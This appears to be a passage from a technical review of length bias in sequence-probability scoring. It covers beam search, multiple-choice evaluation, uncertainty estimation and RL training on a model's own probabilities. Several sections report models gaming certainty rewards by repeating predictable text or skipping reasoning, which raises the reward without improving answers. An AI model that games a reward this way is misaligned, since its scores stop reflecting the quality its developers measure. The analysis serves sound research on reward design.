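With no correction and a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Either correction recovered nearly all the lost quality. The restored lengths are weak evidence that the bonus works, since it was tuned to produce them. The recovery in BLEU is stronger evidence because BLEU was not part of the tuning. Results on sentences of ten words or fewer also suggest that quality fell because outputs were too short. The uncorrected system lost less than 2 BLEU points on these sentences between the narrowest and widest beams, compared with more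 than 20 on the whole test set.

Murray and Chiang prefer the bonus, partly because it has a training objective and partly because beam search can apply it to unfinished outputs. The measured difference is small. The bonus scored slightly higher on METEOR, while on BLEU division by length scored higher for German to English and French to English, the same for English to French, and lower for Russian to English. A length correction is useful only when output lengths are wrong. The uncorrected English to French translations already had about the right length at moderate beam widths, and neither correction matched their best BLEU of 26.1.

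A badly chosen bonus can lower translation quality substantially. Varying γ from 0 to 1.2 changed BLEU by more than 5 points for German to English. With a beam width of 10, the best value was 1.20 for French to English but 0.35 for English to French, even though the two systems had the same design and training data. At 1.20, any token with a probability above 30% raises the score, whereas at 0.35 the probability must be above 70%.

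### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Many benchmarks test a language model by scoring each possible answer as a continuation of the question and counting the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes how the research group's widely used evaluation program handles length. The program reports accuracy as "acc" when it ranks answers by summed log-probability, and as "acc_norm" when it divides that sum by the answer's length in bytes. It deliberately omits division by tokens because that score depends on the tokeniser. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-3, it divided by tokens for most tasks. For ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, it instead subtracted the score each answer gets without the prompt, and EleutherAI notes that the only reason given was better performance.

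*Surface Form Competition* gives a reason for subtraction. Strings that express the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", share its probability, so a correct option can score badly when some of that probability goes to synonyms that aren't on the list. Comparing each option's probability with its probability in a neutral context partly compensates for this.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested sums, averages and subtraction. For the neutral context, they replaced the input with contentless text, such as an empty string or "N/A". They also tested a combined method, which divides the geometric mean of an option's token probabilities by the same mean computed with the contentless input. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

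| Score | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 24.8 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
| Average | 32.8 | 57.3 | 51.6 |
| Sum, less the contentless score | 33.2 | 34.7 | 22.8 |
| Combined method | 37.9 | 58.4 | 59.3 |

Subtraction without averaging helped on OpenBookQA but badly hurt performance on the other two benchmarks for which GPT-3 used it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that short options already have high probabilities, so subtraction penalises them too much and long options are chosen regardless of the question. The combined method had the best average over the three benchmarks for all five models they tested.

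Averaging alone was less useful for sorting text into named categories. Over eight data sets, the same Llama model scored 54.2 with the raw product, 54.7 with averaging and 63.5 with the combined method. The combined method did worse than the raw product on two data sets where the prompt's examples already covered every category and there was less bias to remove.

Two studies from 2026 also find averaging inadequate. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often overcorrects on multiple-choice benchmarks and creates a bias towards long answers. The paper proposes Bayesian accuracy instead, which calculates the probability of each option given an explicit prior over answer length. It showed less length bias than either the sum or the average and needs no extra runs of the model. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder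 than Questions*, found that superficial features of the options affect both the sum and the average. Their alternative measures how much the question shifts the probabilities, which is similar to subtracting the prompt-free score.

Some length bias does not come from summing log-probabilities. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked vision-language models to choose the right description of a picture. GPT-4o identified birds correctly 45% of the time when the right description was shorter than the others, and 93% of the time when it was longer. For a smaller model, subtracting the prompt-free score raised accuracy from 26.6% to 46.5% when the right answer was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 74.5% when it was long.

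Atabuzzaman and colleagues report a similar trade-off for division by nᵃ, but their printed formula cannot have produced their figures. Log-probabilities are negative, so a larger exponent can only help longer options, yet accuracy on short correct answers rose from 30.5% to 41.9% as the exponent went from 0.1 to 1. Their results therefore don't show how dividing by length affects rankings.

### Selecting answers and estimating uncertainty

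According to *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), the simplest way to choose among sampled answers by the model's own probabilities is to keep the one with the highest average log-probability. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) found that this measure, like most of the other confidence measures it tested, favoured longer responses. It also tended to give high confidence to responses with no final answer, often because the model had repeated itself, stopped early or reasoned for too long. Only self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distributions are from uniform, did not favour longer responses.

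Ignoring the easy tokens is a possible fix for the average, but it barely changed the rankings in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026). The paper scores each reasoning trace only on its least probable tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.983 with those from the average over the whole trace. Padding may still be a weakness of the average, but it doesn't distort every comparison.

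Uncertainty estimation uses the same scores to compare answers to different questions, so that a system can flag those most likely to be wrong. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, describe the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the common basis of such methods, but object that it gives every token the same weight. If the question is which planet is known as the Red Planet and the answer is "Mars is the Red Planet", nearly all the information is in "Mars". Their score spreads half the weight evenly over the tokens and assigns the other half according to how much each phrase matters to the answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still uses the plain geometric mean, alongside MARS, to measure how confident models are about facts in their training data.

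Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested whether averaging removes the dependence on length in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They fitted straight lines to uncertainty against output length in translation, summarisation and mathematics. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length. Perplexity and average entropy per token both already divide by length, but they mostly fell as outputs got longer. For Czech-to-English translation with Llama 3.1, the slopes were 0.467 for sequence probability and −0.070 for perplexity. Translation quality showed little or no trend with length, so the slope that remained after averaging was mostly bias.

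Vashurin and colleagues' correction subtracts from each output's uncertainty the amount that the fitted line predicts for its length. If the score is a summed log-probability, this amounts to adding a fixed bonus per token, set by the regression. They measured how well the scores ranked outputs by quality, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On translation, with quality measured by COMET, the correction raised this ranking score by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability and 0.05 for perplexity. The method assumes a linear trend, which may not hold for dialogue or long reasoning.

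Sometimes the dependence on length is useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer answers were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps. The method can keep the part of the length trend that reflects quality by fitting a second line, which requires answers of known quality. Correcting perplexity then added 0.09 on GSM8K, while correcting sequence probability added nothing because it already favoured shorter answers, which were more often correct.

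*TokUR* (2025) found the same pattern when using uncertainty to detect wrong reasoning. Dividing by length made log-likelihood worse at this on all three mathematics data sets but improved self-certainty, whose AUROC on one data set rose from 23.76 to 71.17. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a correct answer scores better than a wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Self-certainty probably improved because it adds a positive amount for every token, so without division it gives the highest confidence to the longest answers.

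Evaluations can hide a length bias or reward it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Some of these, such as word overlap with a reference answer, favour short answers, so an uncertainty score that penalises length looks better than it is. Under such measures, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods, but it came last when another language model judged correctness. The model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges after checking them against human ratings on the task in question.

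### Which correction suits which job

If all the candidates have about the same length, the plain sum works well, as it did in the fixed-length translation searches in the previous section. The sum is also the right score when later calculations need a true probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that length normalisation made only small and inconsistent differences to its uncertainty measure. But with normalisation, the measure could no longer be interpreted in terms of sampling, because a model doesn't sample outputs in proportion to their normalised scores.

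The average is a sensible default for ranking candidates of different lengths without tuning data. It stops empty outputs from ranking first, and it did about as well as a tuned bonus in Murray and Chiang's experiments. However, it favours predictable text, so checking the top-ranked outputs for repetition and boilerplate is worthwhile. If the average favours long outputs too much and a development set is available, dividing the sum by a power of length or by Google's penalty is a compromise between the average and the sum. Both can be tuned directly for quality, whereas Murray and Chiang's method tunes its bonus only for length.

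A fixed bonus is convenient in beam search, but it needs retuning for each model, task and beam width. An explicit prior makes most sense when the input is a good guide to the right length, as in translation, or when benchmark designers want to state their assumption about length openly. Dividing by bytes is better for comparing models with different tokenisers.

Subtracting the prompt-free score, preferably combined with division by length, suits short answers from a fixed list. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense advise against their combined method for free-form text, where it would probably penalise fluent answers. For comparing answers to different prompts, a regression on length takes little compute and also measures the original length bias. Ranking the same outputs by length alone is a useful check on any correction, because a corrected score should rank them better than length does.

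## Predicting what a sequence-probability reward will teach a model

When a sequence score is used as a training reward, its length bias affects what the model learns to write. A short formula gives the policy that training approaches under a fixed reward and a KL penalty, so the effect on output length can be calculated before the run starts.

### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to output y, leaving the prompt out to keep the formulas short. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from p_ref, the best possible policy is

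π*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × [log π*(y) − log p_ref(y) + log Z]. Putting that into the training objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, which reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The formula is valid only if Z is finite, which is guaranteed whenever the reward has an upper bound. Every reward considered here has one, because log-probabilities never exceed 0 and probabilities never exceed 1.

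Z cancels when two outputs are compared:

odds of A against B under π* = odds under p_ref × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A reward lead of β therefore multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

### Three rewards and their optima

Suppose first that the scorer is frozen, so the reward always comes from the reference model's probabilities, however much the policy changes.

With the summed log-probability as the reward, exp(r/β) equals p_ref(y)^(1/β), and the optimum is

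π*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β).

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) derived this optimum, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) identified it as the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A typical output of n tokens has a log-probability of −nh, so its probability is multiplied by exp(−nh/β) before rescaling, which penalises length exponentially.

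With the average log-probability, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + 1/(βn)).

The extra exponent shrinks as n grows, which cancels the growth in the magnitude of the summed log-probability, so a typical output gets the factor exp(−h/β) whatever its length.

With the raw probability, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(p_ref(y)/β).

The factor is nearly 1 for every long output, because p_ref(y) is nearly 0. An output gains noticeably only if its probability is at least about β, and typical outputs are that probable only if they are no longer than ln(1/β)/h tokens. At β = 0.001 and h = 0.3, the limit is 23 tokens.

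Suppose the reference model writes 50-token and 200-token outputs equally often, and every output has an average log-probability of −0.3 nats per token. The summed log-probabilities are −15 and −60. At β = 100, the summed reward multiplies the weight of the short outputs by e^(−0.15) = 0.861 and that of the long ones by e^(−0.60) = 0.549. The share of long outputs falls from 0.50 to 0.549 / (0.861 + 0.549), or 0.39. The table gives this share at other penalty strengths.

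| β | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At β = 1, the summed reward practically eliminates the long outputs. The raw-probability reward has no visible effect at any of these settings, because even the 50-token outputs have a probability of only 3 in 10 million. β would have to be about that small for this reward to have an effect.

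The averaged reward keeps the two lengths balanced only because both have the same average log-probability per token. If the long outputs lost 0.2 nats per token instead of 0.3, their share would rise to 0.52 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 0.1 and over 0.999 at β = 0.01. Training would then favour long outputs because they are more predictable, and under the marginal-token rule from the previous section, padding can make an output more predictable. Summed log-probabilities differ by tens of nats and averages by tenths, so switching a run between the two rewards also requires rescaling β.

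The example also assumes that all outputs of a given length are equally probable. In a real model they aren't, and the tilt moves weight towards the more predictable outputs within each length, which softens the penalty. For the earlier coin, which lands heads 90% of the time and has an entropy of 0.33 nats per toss, the summed reward at β = 1 multiplies the total weight of a length by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for each extra toss, rather than the 0.72 calculated from the entropy alone. The weight still falls exponentially with length, and 150 extra tosses cut it to about 10⁻¹³ of what it was. The averaged reward also slightly favours short outputs, because their averages vary more and so more of them score unusually well by chance. For this coin at β = 0.1, the share of 200-toss sequences against 50-toss ones falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

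### How the tilt reaches the end-of-sequence token

A policy can shorten its outputs only by making the end-of-sequence token more probable at earlier positions. Lowering the sampling temperature raises each next-token distribution to a power separately, without accounting for what follows. *Reasoning with Sampling* proves that this doesn't produce the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole sequences to a power and so favours tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones. The end-of-sequence token is the extreme case, since its only continuation is empty and has probability 1.

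According to Tomihari and Sato, the power distribution multiplies the odds of token a against token b by exp((α − 1)(H_b − H_a)) compared with low-temperature sampling. Here H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of what follows each token. Rényi entropy measures uncertainty, giving more weight to probable outcomes than ordinary entropy does. Nothing follows the end-of-sequence token, so its H is zero. If continuing would mean another 150 tokens at 0.3 nats each, the odds of stopping go up by a factor of e^(45(α − 1)), which is 1.6 at α = 1.01 and about 3 × 10¹⁹ at α = 2.

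Tomihari and Sato also prove that, as α increases, the expected value of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the summed log-probability. They apply this rule to accuracy, but it also predicts changes in length. In the two-length example, the variance of length is 5,625, so the covariance is −0.3 × 5,625, or about −1,690. Raising α from 1 to 1.01 should shorten the mean output by about 16.9 tokens. The exact decrease is 16.6 tokens, from 125 to 108.4.

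For other fixed rewards, the rule holds with α replaced by 1/β and the log-probability replaced by the reward. So a few hundred outputs from the starting model, with their lengths and rewards, are enough to predict, without any training, whether length will initially rise or fall.

By the same rule, sharpening improves accuracy when correct outputs tend to have higher log-probabilities. Tomihari and Sato tested this on mathematics problems, using artificial rewards that agreed with log-probability to different degrees, and found that the gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. Their theory uses the summed log-probability and fixes the output length, but their experiments use the average, so the experiments don't test how the sum affects length.

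### What GRPO does with the same rewards

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. Suppose a group has four rollouts of 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens. The first three have an average log-probability of −0.30 per token and the last has an average of −0.20, so their summed log-probabilities are −15, −30, −60 and −80.

| Tokens | Average log-probability | Advantage, summed reward | Advantage, average reward | Advantage, raw probability |
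|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.30 | +1.23 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 100 | −0.30 | +0.64 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 200 | −0.30 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 400 | −0.20 | −1.33 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The 400-token rollout has the most predictable text but the lowest advantage under the summed reward. Under the average, it is the only rollout with a positive advantage, and the update would be the same whether its higher average came from careful reasoning or from a repeated phrase. In this group, the correlation between reward and length is −0.96 for the sum, +0.92 for the average and −0.59 for the raw probability.

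The raw probabilities run from 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the shortest rollout to 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for the longest. The other three are effectively zero compared with the shortest rollout's, so they get almost the same advantage, even though the 100-token rollout is more than a trillion times as probable as the 200-token one. When one rollout in a group of G is this much more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of √(G − 1) and the others get −1/√(G − 1), and that rollout is usually the shortest. With 16 rollouts, the advantages are +3.87 and −0.26.

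The closed form and GRPO give very different predictions for raw probability. The closed form predicts almost no change for outputs of 50 tokens or more, because the reward differences are negligible next to β. GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, which is just as small, so the update is full-sized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that normalising advantages can hide problems with the scale of a reward, and this is a clear example. The outcome can also depend on the small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The standard deviation here is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so a constant of 10⁻⁶ would cut the winner's advantage from 1.73 to 0.20, and a constant of 10⁻⁴ would cut it to 0.002.

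Dividing the reward by a standard deviation σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by σ. In this group σ is 25.3 for the summed reward and 0.043 for the average. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models on self-certainty, with β set to 0.005. At that setting, if the advantages stayed fixed and training reached its optimum, an advantage lead of 1 would multiply the odds of one response over another by e²⁰⁰. A penalty this weak can't keep the policy near its starting point, so in practice the drift depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps. The closed form is then a better guide to the direction of a run than to where it stops.

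GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout, which changes the strength of the push on each token but not its sign. The advantage of −1.33 for the 400-token rollout is spread over 400 tokens, while the +1.23 for the shortest is spread over 50, so each token of the short rollout gets a push about seven times as strong.

### When the policy scores itself

Many own-output rewards use the current policy as the scorer, so the reward changes whenever the policy does. The KL reference can also be fixed or moving. The table covers all four combinations for the summed reward, assuming that training runs in rounds and that each round reaches its optimum before the scorer or the reference is updated. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to the starting model, p_ref, raised to the power shown. The last column uses the earlier example of 50-token and 200-token outputs.

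| Scorer | KL reference | Exponent after k rounds | Share of long outputs after 10 rounds, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 1 + 1/β | 0.39 |
| Current policy | Frozen | 1 + 1/β + … + 1/βᵏ | 0.39 |
| Frozen | Current policy | 1 + k/β | 0.011 |
| Current policy | Current policy | (1 + 1/β)ᵏ | 0.009 |

When the tilt is weak and the reference stays fixed, a moving scorer makes hardly any difference, but a moving reference lets even a small tilt accumulate. A moving scorer matters a great deal when the tilt is strong. The exponent in the second row settles at β/(β − 1) for β above 1, but for β of 1 or less it grows without limit and the policy ends up on the mode. With a frozen scorer, the exponent at β = 1 would stop at 2.

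When a policy scores its own outputs, its expected summed log-probability equals minus the entropy of its output distribution. The KL penalty contains the same entropy with the opposite sign and a weight of β, so the reward for certainty outweighs the penalty on it when β is below the threshold of 1. An output's entropy is the sum of its next-token entropies, which a policy can reduce by writing fewer tokens or by making each one more predictable. Averaging over tokens removes most of the incentive to write fewer of them but keeps the incentive to make each one predictable. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows this for a reward that averages the next-token entropies directly, which amounts to training the model to minimise that average.

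When the reward is an output's raw probability, the expected reward is the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs, which is the chance that two independent samples are identical. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) proposes this objective and derives an update that weights each sampled output by its own probability. (The derivation drops a factor of two, which only rescales the step.) The weights come from a frozen copy of the latest policy, so the scorer still changes during training. Without GRPO's rescaling, a typical 50-token output has a weight of 3 in 10 million, and the model learns almost entirely from short or near-certain outputs. One variant adds a constant to every weight, but this doesn't help long outputs in particular, because a constant weight contributes nothing to the expected update when the samples come from the current policy.

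A policy that scores itself gets a higher reward as its confidence rises, even if it writes the same text. A 100-token output has a probability of about 10⁻¹³ at 0.3 nats per token, but about 0.05 at 0.03 nats per token. A rising reward curve is therefore poor evidence of better answers. Greater confidence also lets a raw-probability reward distinguish between longer outputs. Under GRPO, it doesn't reduce the pressure towards shorter outputs from a summed log-probability reward, because scaling every log-probability in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged.

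He and colleagues argue that rewards based on a model's own outputs create a loop in which the more probable of two outputs gets a higher reward, becomes more probable still, and so continues to get the higher reward. Their proof sketch covers both raw probability and the per-token average. It works for raw probability, but for the average it holds only between outputs of equal length, since a longer output can be less probable and still have the higher average. Their full convergence proof concerns a different reward, for agreeing with the majority answer among the rollouts. It uses the current policy as the KL reference in every round, like the bottom row of the table, so it doesn't show that collapse is inevitable when the penalty is measured against a fixed model. The loop does occur in practice. When they trained on four problems separately, recomputing the majority at each step, the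 share of rollouts giving the majority answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

### Sharpening, and what its theory assumes about length

Training a model on its own probabilities adds no new information, yet it can improve the model's answers. Huang and colleagues explain the improvement as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on outputs the model already favours. In the worst case, finding a model's most probable output is computationally intractable, while computing the probability of a given output is easy. A model may therefore rate a good answer highly but seldom generate it. Training does the search once, and afterwards the model produces the answer directly.

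A model is called sharpened if, for nearly all prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the base model's most probable response. Even a probability above one half is useful, because greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, is then certain to find that response.

Two methods can train a model to favour its most probable responses. The first samples N responses per prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on those. The second uses reinforcement learning, with the summed log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty weighted by β. The number of samples the first method needs depends on coverage, or how often the base model already produces its most probable response. If that response has a probability of 1 in 100,000, finding it takes on the order of 100,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it explores deliberately,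 but the guarantees also require a small β and a top response that is clearly more probable than the next.

For language models, the theory treats every response as a sequence of the same length H, but the theorems still hold for shorter outputs if these are padded to length H with blank tokens that have probability 1. The theory also assumes that the most probable response is worth finding. This is often true among outputs of equal length, as the fixed-length translation searches showed, but it can fail when lengths vary, because the most probable response may be empty. In that case, a theorem that guarantees convergence to the most probable response also guarantees length collapse. The summed reward also penalises length most at the small β that the theorem requires.

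Huang and colleagues did use outputs of varying length in their experiments, up to 512 tokens. They drew up to 50 responses per prompt from several models and kept the one with the highest summed log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. They attribute some of these drops to models too weak for their log-probabilities to be informative, and others to the selection favouring short responses that skipped the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Selecting by the average log-probability per token generally brought larger gains than selecting by the sum. Fine-tuning on the responses chosen by the sum also improved accuracy in all four cases they tried, with relative gains of 2% to 19% over greedy decoding from the original model.

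These successes can occur even when the model's most probable output is bad, because 50 samples rarely include that output. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear in about one in every 2,000 groups of 50 samples. Poor coverage is therefore useful here, although it is an obstacle in the theory.

Talwar and colleagues removed much of that protection. They trained towards the power distribution with a frozen scorer and outputs of varying length, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4 (equivalent to lowering β from 2 to 1/3). The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short outputs, as the closed form predicts. Two instruction-tuned models did not collapse, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening needs a strong prior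 over length, such as the one produced by chat training.

The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the instruction-tuned models will avoid length collapse. At α = 4, an extra 150 tokens at 0.3 nats each would reduce an answer's weight by a factor of e¹³⁵, which is hard for any prior over length to offset. The models probably avoided collapse partly because the policy learns only from its own samples. Each stage lasted 200 steps, and a model that almost never ends an answer early gives training very few chances to reward early endings.

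## What happened when models were trained on their own probability

When researchers trained models on the raw or summed probability of their own outputs, the outputs got shorter and accuracy eventually fell. Dividing by length removed the automatic penalty on extra tokens, but training on the averaged rewards failed too, because some models filled their answers with repeated text and others still gave very short answers. Accuracy often rose before it fell, so the published results depend heavily on when training stopped.

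### Summed and averaged log-probability

Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on competition mathematics problems with each reward. With the summed log-probability, the 3-billion-parameter model's outputs quickly got shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. (The researchers also write that the reward fell, but they probably mean accuracy, since a summed log-probability should rise as outputs shrink.) With the average log-probability, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote overly long outputs, its training became unstable and its accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that normalisation replaces a bias towards short outputs with a bias towards long ones.

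The two runs used different models, though, and the smaller one was already weak before training. It often answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved only 9.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set, compared with 54.4% for the larger model. Repeated text is easy to predict, so an averaged reward could favour it from the first update. The experiment suggests that an averaged reward can worsen existing repetition, but not that it would cause repetition in a model that writes coherently.

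Zhao and colleagues partly filled this gap with a related experiment that rewarded both models for low next-token entropy, averaged over the output. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward uncertainty.) After a few updates, the smaller model wrote a single character over and over, whatever the prompt. The larger model improved at first, but over two passes through the data its accuracy declined steadily and its responses tended to get longer. An averaged reward can therefore also damage a coherent model, though more slowly.

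### Five rewards on one model

He et al. avoided the problem of mismatched models by testing five rewards on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained it with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty by default. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and measured accuracy on American mathematics contests.

| Reward | Divided by length? | Outcome |
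|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | No | Length collapse |
| Average log-probability | Yes | Repetition collapse |
| Low average next-token entropy | Yes | Repetition collapse |
| Self-certainty | Yes | Gradual decline |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Not applicable | Gradual decline |

The length collapse under raw probability agrees with the previous section's analysis of GRPO. In repetition collapse, the model fills its output with repeated, easily predicted text. Each extra repetition lowers the total log-probability only slightly and brings the average per token closer to zero.

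He and colleagues suggest that a geometric mean or an average log-probability would probably reduce the raw probability's bias towards brevity. But their comparison already included the average log-probability, under the name "trajectory-level entropy". The main text and the appendix both define it as the summed log-probability divided by the number of tokens. Elsewhere they describe it as a total, but the repetition they observed is what an average would produce. Their suggestion is therefore right about brevity, but one of their own runs shows that averaging can lead to repetition instead.

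The geometric mean is unlikely to do much better than the average log-probability, because GRPO would compute almost the same advantages from either. If four rollouts have average log-probabilities of −0.35, −0.30, −0.25 and −0.20, and these are the rewards, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With the geometric mean as the reward, the advantages are −1.32, −0.47, +0.42 and +1.36.

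Tuning mostly changed when training collapsed. A higher sampling temperature delayed collapse for raw probability and for both rewards that ended in repetition. Using 16 or more rollouts per problem made it happen sooner, as did small mini-batches, which make GRPO learn from rollouts from a slightly outdated policy. A KL penalty made little difference except with self-certainty, where it prevented collapse. Even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings in a longer run, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

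The average log-probability also had a weakness unrelated to length. He and colleagues used it to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its initial top answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. No length correction can fix this, because a wrong answer can be as long and as predictable as a right one. Training on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two unseen problems it had previously got wrong.

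### Early gains from short runs

This rise and fall helps explain why the first reports were so positive. *Confidence Is All You Need* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a raw-probability objective for only 10 or 20 steps, using 16 samples per question. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest that also supplied the training questions. According to the paper, the original model often failed to work properly under the same direct evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a usable form.

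These gains are also weak evidence that raw probability works as a reward. The published algorithm adds a constant (0.1 in the paper's example) to each answer's weight. At 0.3 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so practically all of its weight comes from the constant, and training does little to favour the more probable answers.

*Confidence Is All You Need* presents shorter answers as a benefit of the method but doesn't measure the reduction. The problem printed in its main example asks for the smallest value of a number for which a graph meets a particular line at least twice. The shorter response instead gives the largest value for which the graph meets every horizontal line, and the paper marks it correct. Either the printed problem or the marking is wrong, so the example can't show that the response was shortened without making it worse.

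Agarwal and colleagues made similar claims for entropy minimisation in 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they argued that instruction-tuned models already have reasoning abilities that lowering entropy can bring out without labelled answers. They tried three methods: fine-tuning a model on its own outputs to reduce its entropy, reinforcement learning with one of two entropy-based rewards, and adjusting the next-token distributions during generation without changing the model.

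Later papers disagree about whether those rewards were sums or averages. Zhao and colleagues describe a sum of next-token entropies, while He and colleagues give formulas that divide by length. Anyone reproducing the method should first check which was used.

### Averaged rewards that still shortened outputs

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest fall in length under averaged rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long reasoning traces, on 6,753 programming problems. They used 16 rollouts per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens and no KL penalty. After 10 steps, responses averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049 tokens under four certainty rewards, and to about 5,300 under a reward for passing tests.

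All four certainty rewards were averages over tokens: the average log-probability, low average next-token entropy, self-certainty, and the average gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Averaging already divides by length, so a lack of length normalisation didn't cause the outputs to shrink.

A model can raise the average by adding tokens that are more predictable than the rest or by leaving out tokens that are less predictable. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in reasoning traces have low entropy and a small fraction have high entropy. If the high-entropy tokens are concentrated in passages where the model explores a problem, skipping those passages raises the average.

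Suppose a 7,300-token response consists of 6,300 tokens of reasoning at −0.35 nats each and 1,000 tokens of code and explanation at −0.10 each. Its average log-probability is −0.32. If the model can drop the reasoning and still produce the last 1,000 tokens at −0.10 each, the average rises to −0.10. The program may well be wrong, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is correct. The model could also raise the average by keeping the reasoning and repeating an easily predicted line until it reaches the token limit.

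Jin and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Their measure of reasoning-related tokens fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 under the certainty rewards, but only to 11.4 under the correctness reward. The share of repeated text in the short responses rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. The correctness run also used GRPO, which suggests that GRPO alone didn't cause the collapse. The milder shortening in that run may have come from the token limit, because an unfinished program can't pass its tests.

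Other researchers deliberately use the link between entropy and length. *PEAR* (2025) uses entropy to control reasoning length without an explicit token budget, and reports that accuracy holds up. *ERR+* (2026) disputes this, arguing that penalising average entropy in the reasoning acts as a proxy for penalising length and lowers accuracy by suppressing exploration. The link doesn't always run in the same direction, though. In the data behind *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, longer responses had higher average log-probabilities, so rewarding that average would have favoured them.

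Responses grew longer in some of Jin and colleagues' follow-up runs and shorter in others. The table gives the final response length in tokens, with accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, in brackets. The runs lasted different numbers of steps, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Reward | 8 rollouts | 12 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 16 rollouts, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
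| Average log-probability | 1,340 (14.1%) | 1,080 (12.5%) | 8,000 (13.9%) | 1,170 (14.2%) |
| Low next-token entropy | under 1,400 (13.1%) | under 1,400 (12.9%) | 8,100 (13.9%) | 1,038 (12.7%) |
| Gap between top two tokens | 1,380 (13.4%) | 950 (12.5%) | 8,180 (13.3%) | 1,170 (14.1%) |
| Self-certainty | about 3,100 (14.6%) | about 3,100 (14.2%) | 607 (9.3%) | 1,460 (13.0%) |

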